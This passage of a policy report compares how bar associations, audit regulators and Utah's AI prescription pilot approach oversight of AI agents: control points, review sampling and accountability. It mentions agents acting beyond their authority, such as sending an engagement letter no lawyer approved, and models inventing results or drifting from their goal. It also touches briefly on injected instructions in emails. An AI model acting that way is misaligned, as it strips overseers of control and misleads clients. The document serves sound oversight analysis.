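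The committee recommends clear disclaimers on the website and the chatbot. These help when a chatbot merely sounds like a lawyer, but they would help much less here. A general notice that chatting creates no lawyer-client relationship is weak against a later letter that addresses her by name and offers one.

The opinion's firmest language concerns preparation. Lawyers may use a chatbot only if they have taken reasonable steps to become competent with it. They must confirm that the information it handles is reasonably secure, and they must keep evaluating the product. The committee wants them to examine both the vendor and the other companies whose software the product relies on. Lawyers must also be careful that the chatbot doesn't mislead people about the firm or try to give legal advice.

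The committee uses softer wording for what happens while the system is running. It says it "would be prudent" for the software to automatically notify a responsible lawyer of each interaction, so that the lawyer can promptly review it and see whether a relationship has arisen. A footnote allows trained staff to do this instead. Given the duty to supervise, the committee also says it "would be prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for a chatbot's autonomous actions.

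The opinion uses its mildest language for the last of these precautions, the only one that would have stopped the engagement letter in its own example. With notification, the lawyer learns of the letter only after it has been sent. The committee also says that lawyers should review all of a chatbot's communications so that they can promptly correct any misstatements, but this too assumes that the correction will come in time.

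The committee had reason not to require a lawyer's approval for every autonomous action. Oregon's Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts, and requiring approval of a chatbot's answer about where to park would be unreasonable. But the committee could have written a narrower duty, under which no system may send an engagement letter until a lawyer has decided to take the case. It came close when it said it was important for lawyers to interview each prospective client before forming a relationship, though the reason it gave was that a chatbot may fail to notice that someone is too distressed to choose a lawyer sensibly.

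The phrase "would be prudent" may not protect a careless lawyer much in practice. The committee ties the advice to the duty of supervision, so a lawyer whose agent had sent such a letter would have to explain how ignoring a published warning about this counted as reasonable effort. A lawyer who had blocked the agent from sending letters would have a good case for having made that effort, even without approving anything.

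Blocking is also the better remedy for agents that create other agents. The firm can't list in advance every helper the system might create, but the helpers normally work through connections the firm has given the system as a whole. If the system can't send attachments to outsiders, none of its helpers can send an engagement letter, regardless of their reasoning about the goal.

The committee also wants lawyers to approve a chatbot's "autonomous learning", which is harder to put into practice. It describes agents as growing more intelligent and versatile over time. Most products built on language models don't continuously retrain themselves on a firm's conversations. Their behaviour changes when the vendor updates the model, or when the system stores notes and rereads them later. A firm can ask to approve updates and inspect the notes, but there may be no separate learning step for a lawyer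 to approve.

### Alabama's checkpoint before any action

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), published in May as Formal Opinion 2026-01, distinguishes generative from agentic AI with an example from litigation. A generative tool drafts a discovery response when a lawyer asks for one. An agent might detect that the firm has opened a new file, draft the response, email it to the client, put the deadline in the calendar and update the case records, "all without further attorney input".

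The Alabama State Bar considers AI "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant", a position California avoided. Its instructions on agents appear under the heading "Best Practices" but are phrased as commands. They tell lawyers not to use an agent on client matters without "a documented human review checkpoint before any action", to put in writing which tasks the agent may perform autonomously, and to audit its activity logs regularly.

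The first two instructions are in tension, because if a person must review every action beforehand, the written list of autonomous tasks will be empty. Perhaps the checkpoint can be a single review of a whole workflow, after which the agent performs the listed tasks alone. Or "action" may mean only steps that affect somebody outside the firm. Either reading would be sensible, but the opinion doesn't specify which applies.

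The checkpoint must come before any action "taken on the AI's behalf", wording that adds to the difficulty. In agency law, that phrase would make the AI the principal and somebody else its agent. The drafters presumably meant actions the AI takes for the lawyer, but the phrase could also describe a secretary who sends out what the AI has written.

For client intake, the rest of the opinion points towards the strict view. Its checklist includes whether the lawyer has reviewed AI-generated client communications before they go out. In one of its examples, a website chatbot offers specific legal advice without review and without making clear that it isn't a lawyer. The bar says this may amount to the unauthorised practice of law, for which the lawyer who installed the chatbot may be responsible. Under Alabama's opinion, a person would have had to review Oregon's engagement letter before it was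 sent.

The opinion also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents, which Steven Cordero of the law firm Akerman proposed in December 2025. Some describe limits that software can enforce. For example, an agent that must not open nonpublic information without a lawyer's direction can be denied access to it. Others only state a goal. Telling a language model not to hallucinate doesn't enable it to detect when it is hallucinating.

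The first commandment requires an agent to accept prompts only from the attorney. This brings back the tool assumption. An intake agent can't strictly obey the commandment, because the emails it answers come from the public and influence what it does next. A narrower rule would be worth having, under which the agent treats a stranger's email as information and never as an instruction, but language models don't reliably separate the two. The Alabama State Bar repeats Cordero's own warning that built-in values won't be enough and that lawyers must still oversee the system.

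### New York and Florida at the end of the year

In October, the New York State Bar Association approved guidelines that cover human assistants, vendors and automated systems in one guideline and agents in another, titled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The title emphasizes permission, which is where Oregon's example went wrong.

Florida's bar may soon go further than the others. Robert reported on 3 December that, under the bar's proposed advisory opinion, agents would never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgement. A bar committee was due to vote on it the following week, and the board of governors would probably hold a final vote in the spring.

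Part of this guidance appeared in Florida's 2024 opinion, which told lawyers not to delegate the negotiation of claims to generative AI, according to a summary on JD Supra. But "never" is stronger than California's demand for review, and it makes more sense for some acts than for others. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath, and each question depends on the last answer. If an agent asked the questions, a lawyer would have no time to approve each one beforehand, so a ban is the natural alternative to review.

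Negotiating by email leaves time for review between messages. If an agent drafts each counter-offer and a lawyer decides whether to send it, the lawyer is arguably the one negotiating. The ban would then apply only to an agent that sends offers by itself, and the result would be close to California's.

The proposal also says clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. It gives the example of a lawyer who asks a system with broad access to manage a calendar. The system could assign agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify invitees and prepare agendas.

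Those tasks carry risks that a lawyer might overlook when handing over a calendar, because none of them resembles a deposition or a negotiation. Florida generally requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation, so the agent could break the law by recording its first meeting. An invitation sent to the wrong person could reveal that someone has consulted a divorce lawyer. To prevent such harms, the lawyer has to decide before handing over the calendar what the agent may open, record and send.

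## Tested systems and control points in audit guidance

At a large audit firm, a central technical team can settle questions like these before any auditor uses the software. The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance for such teams, so it covers how to test a system well enough that people can rely on it without checking everything it does. The bars mostly leave that question to the individual lawyer.

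Auditors already work with incomplete checks. They examine enough of a company's records to be reasonably confident that its accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to the people who use the accounts. A tool that finds nine out of every ten risky items may be a real help to them, even though a lawyer can't file a brief in which one in ten citations doesn't exist.

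### Agency without accountability

The Financial Reporting Council accepts that agentic systems have functional agency but leaves accountability with firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorised to sign audit reports. According to *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, they remain fully responsible however autonomous a tool becomes.

The FRC's account of the human in the loop affects an auditor's daily work more. The human in the loop is a person who "directs, authorises or reviews" a system's actions or outputs while it runs. In a non-agentic system, someone prompts each action and reviews it as appropriate. In an agentic system, the person may set the goal, supply information and oversee the work at control points, where the system stops for a decision.

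The FRC openly states the assumption that AI is a tool and applies it only to the systems it fits. An agent works unattended between control points, and its designers, rather than the auditor, may have set its goal in advance.

### What the orchestrator does and how it fails

The FRC divides an agentic system into components. A language model acting as orchestrator proposes the next step. Separate software, the workflow engine, calls the other components, supplies their prompts and controls which tools the model can use. This division helps safety because the engine can follow a fixed rule even when the model's proposal is bad.

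The orchestrator may have up to four responsibilities, and the Financial Reporting Council describes a way each can go wrong. The illustrative examples in the last column concern an agent whose goal is to find contracts, including those of an Irish subsidiary, on which a company may have recorded revenue too early.

| Responsibility | Possible failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | The model leaves out part of it | The agent ignores the Irish subsidiary |
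| Planning the work | Faulty reasoning produces an unsuitable plan | The agent looks only at contracts with late invoices |
| Integrating results | The model invents a conclusion and attributes it to another component | The agent reports that a search found no refund clauses, though the search never looked for any |
| Managing iteration and feedback | The goal drifts | The agent ends up looking for unusual contracts of any kind |

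Drift occurs because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the system compresses earlier material to make room, and that material may include the original instruction. "Contracts on which the company may have recorded revenue too early" could become "contracts with revenue problems" and then "problem contracts". Each version is a passable summary of the one before, but by the end the agent is working competently on a different question.

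The FRC suggests requiring the system to record its goal, current state and key intermediate results, and adding a final step that tests the output against the initial goal. A designer could go further and insert the goal's original wording into every prompt. That would deal with most drift from the goal, but it wouldn't help if the model had misinterpreted the goal to begin with.

Testing each component separately isn't enough. Small errors can grow as components pass results to one another, and information can become distorted over several steps even if every component works as it should.

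### Three risks and four mitigations

The Financial Reporting Council groups the risks to audit quality under three headings. The first is deficient output, such as an invented or missing fact.

The second is misuse of a sound output. An auditor might ask a tool to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts, then treat the result as a summary of the full contracts. The auditor could then miss an obligation for which the company should have set money aside.

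The third is a method that doesn't meet auditing standards even when everyone follows it correctly. An AI tool can examine every contract a company has, but it may provide weaker evidence about each one than a person would get by testing a few. A firm that overlooks this difference will think its evidence is stronger than it is.

All three concern audit quality. The FRC deliberately leaves out other dangers, including cybersecurity. It lists connectors to email and transaction systems among an agent's possible components, but it describes the harm from a faulty connector as a deficient output. If an audit agent sent one customer's balance to another, the audit opinion might still be right, and the incident would fit none of the three headings well.

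Against deficient output, the FRC offers four kinds of mitigation.

Design includes choosing the components and dividing the work into manageable steps. It also includes "scope and authority boundary rules", which specify what the system may do, which tools it may use and when it needs a person's authorisation.

**Certification** is a firm's own process for confirming that a tool works as intended. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so a tool certified for reading leases would need more work before auditors used it on loan agreements. Firms can seldom inspect a vendor's training data, which makes testing the outputs more important. The tests may cover ordinary cases, unusual ones and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. A firm may certify the tool again after an update, a change of use or repeated poor results.

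Staff education and governance cover when and how to use a tool. A firm may require auditors to choose prompts from a library because it can test those beforehand, which it can't do with prompts that auditors write themselves as they work.

The FRC distinguishes between human review, which means checking the final output, and human oversight, which takes place at control points while an agent is still working. A control point can come when an intermediate result is ready, when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity.

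The FRC lets firms rely more on some controls and less on others. If a tool performs well in testing and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that they may need to review its output less. It also accepts a procedure with a higher risk of deficient output if, overall, the procedure reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. The California bar's instruction to review and approve "all outputs" does not allow such trade-offs.

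### The contract-review example

In one of the FRC's two worked examples, a generative tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system might be good enough to make reading the minutes unnecessary, but was too uncertain about current models to try.

The other example concerns revenue. A company that signs a three-year service contract usually can't count all the money as income in the first year, and bonuses, refunds and bundled services make the timing harder to judge. Auditors therefore test a sample of contracts, often choosing the ones most likely to cause trouble. The firm builds a tool to make that choice:

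1. The software divides the uploaded contracts into sections and gives each section a stable label, so that the model can cite it.
2. The language model reads each contract and extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a term over a certain length, and the tool simply records them.
3. Others need judgement, such as whether a contract contains one promise or several separate ones. The model evaluates these with a prompt written for each indicator, and can look up accounting material that the firm has selected.
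4. An ordinary calculation turns the indicators into a risk score for each contract.
5. Every contract with a score above a threshold goes into the sample, and the auditor can see which indicators put it there.

The auditor then tests the selected contracts in detail. By default, the auditor checks that the selection as a whole is consistent with what the team knows about the company, but nobody checks whether the tool classified each contract correctly. While testing, the auditor must also watch for signs that the tool is misclassifying contracts.

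The firm has reasons for this beyond saving time. It has specialists set the weights and the threshold, tests the model on each prompt separately, then tests the whole tool on contracts from different sectors. It also knows which other revenue checks the auditors will do, so it can work out how much assurance this one must provide. If the tool isn't good enough at finding risky contracts, the firm can lower the threshold and test more contracts.

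### Five missed contracts

The FRC gives no error rates, so these figures are illustrative. A company has 1,000 contracts, of which 50 are high-risk. The tool catches 90% of those, so it selects 45 and misses 5. It also selects 60 contracts that are not high-risk, which gives the auditor 105 to test.

This result compares well with some alternatives. A random sample of 105 would include only about five of the 50. Experienced auditors would do better than chance but would probably find fewer than 45. A missed contract also isn't necessarily a misstatement, because the company may have accounted for it correctly.

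The auditor who tests the 105 contracts never opens the five, which are among the 895 left out. One of the tested contracts might contain a clue, such as a reference to a side letter that changed the terms for several other customers, but the auditor would need some luck. Comparing the selection with what the team knows about the company would expose a large gap, such as the tool picking nothing from a division known for generous refunds, but it wouldn't expose five scattered contracts.

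The central technical team knows from its tests that the tool misses about one high-risk contract in ten, but not which ones it missed at this company. The miss rate may also be different at this company. The Financial Reporting Council reasons that, because nobody reviews each contract, performance in testing is a good proxy for performance in use. That is right about the software, which works the same way in both settings, but the contracts may differ. If unusual wording cut the catch rate to 70%, the tool would miss 15 high-risk contracts instead of 5. The auditor would see a slightly shorter list and have no reason to suspect a problem.

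The firm in the example tries to prevent this by testing the tool on contracts that vary in their terminology and by setting criteria for when teams may use it. The firm could also have someone read a random sample of the contracts the tool left out, though the example doesn't include this step. Reading 60 of the 895 would give only about a 29% chance of finding at least one of the five high-risk contracts the tool missed, and a 95% chance would require reading about 400. But a small sample would be quite good at revealing a major failure. If the tool had missed 40 of the 50 high-risk contracts, reading 60 of those it left out would turn up at least one about 93% of the time. These percentages assume that the reader recognises the risk on seeing it.

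Board Agenda, a corporate governance magazine, reports that the FRC reviewed six big audit firms in 2025 and found that most had a process for certifying automated tools, but none monitored how the tools affected audit quality. A week before publishing the guidance, the FRC announced that it would carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality management. If a certified tool performs badly at a particular company, the audit firm is therefore the most likely to find out, but only if it monitors the tool's performance.

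FRC's *AI in Audit* (2025) explains how firms should document AI tools under the British quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, which requires them to record how they have addressed the risk of using unsuitable technology. In the contract example, the company's audit file records which contracts the tool selected, the indicators it found and the tests the auditor performed. The firm keeps the rest of the documentation centrally, so an inspector who read only the audit file would learn about the 105 contracts but not the tool's catch rate.

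### Asking for help when unsure

The contract tool's control points aren't fixed. The firm's prompts tell the model to ask a person if it isn't confident about whether to extract a passage or how to evaluate it, so the model determines when anyone looks at its work.

This arrangement assumes that the model's mistakes tend to come with some signal of uncertainty, and that the model acts on that signal. If the 90% catch rate already includes human help, then the five missed contracts are the ones the tool didn't refer to a person, or the ones that person got wrong.

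Omissions are the hardest case. If a model reading a 70-page contract misses a sentence on page 58 that lets the customer return unsold stock, it extracts no passage for the evaluation step to flag as uncertain.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) expects escalation to help where "the LLM is aware that it lacks some relevant domain expertise". Earlier, it writes that such models have no "true understanding of meaning, context or logic". Both statements can be true, because a statistical signal could track a model's errors without the model understanding anything. But a firm has to find out whether a signal does so for its own task. The FRC warns that some models sound confident when they are wrong, and the study of Indian contract law found confident errors in every tool it tested.

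The hypothetical firm tests escalation by including some intentionally ambiguous contracts to see whether the model flags them. This shows whether the model flags cases that people find ambiguous, but not whether it flags clear cases that it is about to get wrong.

A better test would measure how many of its potential errors the model flags for a person to review. Suppose the certification team has 200 contracts that it knows are high-risk, and the model would misjudge 40 of them on its own. If the model flags 20 of those 40 and a person corrects them, the tool catches 180 contracts, or 90%, and the model has flagged half of its potential errors. The team would also need to count how often the model flags harmless contracts, since a model that flagged every contract would score perfectly and save no work.

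Firms can also use triggers that don't depend on a model's reports about itself. The FRC suggests having several models attempt the same task, or having one review another's work, and a firm could send any disagreement to an auditor. An ordinary program could flag any contract that contains the word "return" if the model extracted nothing about returns from it. These methods can miss errors, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and a contract may express a right of return in other words. But they would still catch some errors that the model had not marked as uncertain.

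### Agents that plan their own work

The FRC says that the contract tool shows "some agentic behaviour" but that its agency is "bounded within an entirely human-designed workflow". The tool can't add a risk indicator, skip a step or write to the company for a missing page. The FRC recognises that some orchestrators design their own work programme, and that this brings more flexibility and possibly more risk, but it gives no worked example of such an orchestrator.

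Such an agent would be harder to certify. If asked to find the riskiest contracts, it might use refund clauses and long terms as indicators at one company and quite different indicators at the next. Auditors could infer little about the second plan from a catch rate measured on the first. The FRC says that where auditors write their own prompts, central testing may provide less confidence and more extensive review may be appropriate. The same reasoning should apply when a model writes the plan.

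Control points could make up for some of this. An auditor could approve the agent's list of indicators before it reads any contracts, which would take minutes and could prevent the most serious planning mistakes. The workflow engine could hold every message to the company until someone released it. The agent could also stop after its first 50 contracts so the auditor could compare its results with the original goal. All of these fit the FRC's criteria for placing control points, but a firm has to work out the combination for itself.

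The FRC lists decisions by the people at the control points among the causes of deficient output, because an auditor may not understand the task or may trust the machine too readily. When an auditor approves the agent's list of indicators without knowing the company's business, the approval delays the work and adds little.

Audit firms are adopting AI agents without waiting for a worked example. In March the FRC wrote that agentic AI was "expected to follow" other AI in audit. Less than three weeks later, FutureCFO's *EY unveils enterprise-scale agentic AI for audit* (2026) reported that EY was building agents into a system used for 160,000 audit engagements worldwide. EY expects the system to tailor workflows to each engagement. That could mean anything from choosing among tested templates to writing a new plan, and writing a new plan would go well beyond the FRC's example. By September,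 according to ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026), EY had rolled out agents across its global audit operations, with humans in the loop.

### How the profession received the guidance

The FRC's approach works best for a firm with its own designers and testers. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the institute's Ian Pay objects that smaller firms don't have such teams and rely heavily on outside providers. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, points out that most AI tools now used in audit are features added to existing products. He wanted advice on what to ask vendors.

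A firm with three audit partners is unlikely to have 200 contracts with known answers on which to test a new feature. It could ask the vendor for a catch rate and a description of the contracts used to measure it. The FRC says that assurance from third parties can be valuable, but that a firm may still test the tool for its own purposes. A small firm might realistically run the tool alongside its usual method on two or three audits and compare the selections.

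Clark also complained that the FRC had "buried" automation bias in a single paragraph. The guidance mentions it on five pages, but only in passing, so the complaint is fair in substance. The FRC tells firms to train staff in strategies for avoiding the bias but doesn't describe any.

Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that some readers had found it dense. He advises frontline auditors to focus on its two examples. That is sensible advice, but neither example covers an agent that plans its own work.

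Other professional bodies mainly repeated the FRC's message. Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, summarised the guidance for members of the Scottish institute, ICAS, and restated that ultimate responsibility rests with the human auditor. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), in *AI related risks in audit*, adds that the need for human review and oversight "cannot be overstated". The FRC's position is more qualified. It treats human review as one of four mitigations, and its contract example does not have a human check each classification.

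### Audit bodies outside the UK

The FRC called its guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator. By early December 2026, the American regulator and the international standard setter had published nothing comparable about overseeing agents.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing standards used in many countries, has come closest. It held eight roundtables in late 2025 with more than 240 participants. *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), the IAASB's summary, reports that participants expected agents eventually to "orchestrate end-to-end audit processes" and regarded human oversight as non-negotiable. The summary defines agentic AI as AI that can accomplish a specific goal "with limited supervision" and links to an IBM web page, as several bar associations did for generative AI.

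The board chose to issue non-authoritative guides, which it can write and update faster than standards. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* sets out the board's working hypothesis that the existing quality management standards are adequate for new technology if firms get more help applying them. The expert group advising on the guides includes staff from the FRC and the American and Canadian audit regulators, so the FRC's ideas about certification and control points may spread through the group.

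The first guide came out on 11 November 2026. It explains what an AI-enabled tool is, how to assess its risks, and what firms and audit teams are responsible for. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* schedules a guide for April or May 2027 on using and overseeing tools during an audit, and another for July or August on monitoring them after deployment. The contract example leaves more to the firm on these two subjects than on any other.

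Binding standards are changing more slowly and in more general terms. In August 2026 the IAASB proposed revising three of them, including the one on audit evidence, with comments due by 15 December. Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks* reports that the board prefers principles to rules about particular technologies. The board may also replace the phrase "automated tools and techniques", according to IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026). A new definition could distinguish software that calculates from software that decides what to do next.

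In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed "clear principle-based guidance on responsible AI use", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The board got new leadership early in 2026 and asked the public about its priorities. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that dozens of the replies put AI at or near the top.

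The PCAOB has amended its standards on audit evidence and responding to risk, and the changes apply in full to calendar-year 2026 audits. They cover technology-assisted analysis of electronic information, but the board said they don't address AI in particular or how firms govern their AI tools. Firms therefore assume that the older standards permit AI if they validate it properly. *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, from California's society of accountants (CalCPA), notes that the board has never confirmed this.

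Inspectors have nevertheless begun to find deficiencies in how firms document their use of AI. CalCPA describes firms that used AI to look for anomalies in accounting entries but did not document how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they evaluated its false alarms. Missing documentation of this kind counts as a deficiency even if the AI was right. An inspector who asks only about false alarms would still not learn about the five missed contracts, because the tool raised no alarm for them. A PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors might instead demand so much documentation that AI becomes more expensive to defend than picking samples by hand.

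Auditors of unlisted American companies follow standards from the AICPA, which published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. In it, the AICPA asks the partner leading an audit to understand the AI tools in use, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. In *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, Bacudo (2026) mentions tools throughout but never agents. The AICPA plans to add questions and answers on using AI in audits.

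Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *AI and trust in the profession* (2026) mentions agents only to say that its considerations apply "regardless of how the technology is deployed", whether through agents or chatbots. That may be enough for honesty or confidentiality, but it doesn't help an auditor decide where an agent should stop and wait. The question doesn't arise with a chatbot, which stops after every answer.

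## Regulating the doctor and not the machine: medical boards and Utah's AI prescriptions

When a prescription runs out, a licensed prescriber normally has to renew it. American medical boards have built their guidance on AI around that person. Utah is testing whether software can do the prescriber's work, first for renewals and, since October 2026, for some new prescriptions.

### What the federation asks of doctors

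A taskforce that the FSMB convened after a 2019 symposium concluded that boards should think of AI as a tool for medical practice. The federation's AI policy, adopted in April 2024, keeps to this view. Under the policy, boards regulate "only the licensed physicians that use those tools", and the physician answers for any harm. The federation also warns boards against trying to regulate things outside their purview.

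The federation wants boards to scrutinize doctors more closely as the risk to patients from their AI tools rises. A chart in the policy shows that risk rising as a tool's functions come closer to the practice of medicine. On this reasoning, a board should pay little attention to a doctor who uses AI to schedule appointments and a lot to one who uses it to choose treatments.

A doctor should be ready to explain why they followed an AI system's treatment advice, and should document why they rejected it. The reason for rejecting it should generally be that following it would have fallen below the standard of care. Carrying out a recommendation without thinking about it may also fall below that standard, "no matter how positive the outcome may be".

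The federation accepts that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow, and it doesn't want boards to ban them outright. It still expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI arrived at its output and to explain why acting on it met the standard of care. A doctor can justify prescribing a drug by citing the patient's symptoms and the published evidence. It is harder to interpret the AI's output honestly, because a doctor who can't inspect the model can only guess how it produced that output.

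These duties all assume that a doctor sees the recommendation and makes a decision. But as software does more of the work, the doctor usually sees less of each case. At the top of the federation's chart, where the federation wants doctors to bear the most responsibility, there may be no doctor who has formed any view of the patient. If a board then asked for a rationale, the doctor named on the prescription could explain only why they trusted the system.

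The federation left room for change by advising boards to examine how their state's law defines the practice of medicine, so that they keep oversight of those who provide health care, "human or otherwise". Software that prescribes may not be practising medicine if the definition covers only what people do. If the definition covers the act, whoever or whatever performs it, the company running the software may be practising without a licence. The state could then order the company to stop, but its medical board could not suspend the company's licence because there would be none.

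### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and a network of doctors who see patients by video. Its partner in the pilot is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can set a rule aside for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The aim is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

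Suppose a man in rural Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat and has three tablets left. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), he proves his identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The software reads the label and checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for more recent records. It then asks him whether the drug is working, what side effects he has noticed, what else he takes and how his health has changed.

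If a patient's answers fit the guidelines, the software sends the patient's pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the information conflicts or the case looks complicated, it refers the patient to a doctor, and patients can ask for one at any point. The software may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the charge at $4.

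The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In the second phase, the man may have collected his tablets before a doctor looks at his case, and in the third, probably no doctor will ever look at it. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets five of them seriously wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample about 41%. Over a year, the 5% sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60 errors. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a recurring fault in the software, but it would not directly help most of the 60 patients.

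### Who answers for a renewal that nobody reviewed

Every renewal carries a doctor's name. In its published answers, the state says this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched".

The Doctronic agreement is hard to reconcile with that. In it, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider.

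During the first phase this probably matters little, because a doctor who reviews renewals does more than lend a name. Suppose, though, that in the third phase the man mentions blood in his urine and the software renews his apixaban anyway. If a licensing authority wanted to discipline someone, it would have these candidates:

- **The software** has no licence.
- **Doctronic** has the division's promise not to treat its AI renewals as unlawful conduct, as long as it keeps to the agreement.
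- **The named doctor** has the promise described above.
- **The pharmacist** doesn't work for Doctronic and so falls outside the promise, but may have seen only a renewal marked as coming from an AI system, without the conversation behind it.

The professional most exposed to discipline may thus be the one who knew least about the decision.

The agreement preserves the man's right to sue, and if Doctronic broke its terms and couldn't fix the problem, the division could take its usual action against the company. The office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is more power than a board has over a doctor, who is normally entitled to a hearing before losing a licence. But none of this requires a licensing authority to decide whether this renewal met the standard of care for this patient, though a court might decide it if he came to harm and sued.

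The state's best reply is that a doctor does take part, but at an earlier stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a doctor approves each refill either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Some medical care already works this way. Standing orders let nurses vaccinate people whom no doctor has examined, and a doctor can give a good rationale for one.

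A doctor who wrote a bad protocol has arguably done more than lend their name to it, so the division might still be able to discipline them. The comparison with standing orders is weaker when it comes to carrying out the protocol, because a nurse who follows a standing order also has a licence and can notice that someone looks ill.

### The medical board's letter

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main argument was that a refill is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. It warned that patients who keep refilling without this check may stay on outdated treatment for years.

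The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role was advisory, and added that such letters should come out of public meetings. On safety, they justified their refusal by saying that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot beforehand and that it was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal.

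That answer works well for April 2026 but less well for the third phase, which the directors described as semi-autonomous renewal with random sampling. They said the software would reach that phase only after proving safe in the first two, so the argument depends on what would count as proof of safety.

The board overstated its case when it wrote that there is a reason refills "require physician authorization", because some don't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) points out that a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, and that most states have similar rules. In ordinary clinics, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, so software that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough.

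The memo acknowledges the limits of this comparison. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them. Past records are also most useful in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The pharmacy network can show that the man with the irregular heartbeat has been collecting his apixaban, but not that a blood test last month found his kidneys getting worse.

The office considered requiring patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment. It recommended a milder rule, under which Doctronic would urge patients to accept one or the other and record the reason if they declined. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, by one estimate the memo cites, and a strict rule might have excluded the people with the most to gain. The office also argued that requiring records would add little safety, partly because a doctor was already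 reviewing every renewal. That reason is weaker, because the pilot is designed to end that review.

The memo also proposed safeguards for particular drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about them:

- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm.
- Before each renewal of apixaban, the software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor.
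- Patients on apixaban would also see a doctor at about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file.

Under these rules the man's answer about blood in his urine would trigger a human review even in the third phase.

Finally, the office objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted both provisions removed for renewals because Doctronic, through its AI, was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. In this report's terms, the office recognised functional agency in the system and assigned accountability to the company. The federation's policy, under which a physician must be responsible, does not provide for that arrangement.

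### What the pilot has found so far

After about three months, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, adds that where the software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, the risk was no higher than "minor-to-moderate", according to Doctronic's analyses. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

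The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be overcautious. This is encouraging, but the slides give no figures. If the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion, some of the agreement may also be automation bias, which the trials of doctors given flawed AI advice found even among those with training.

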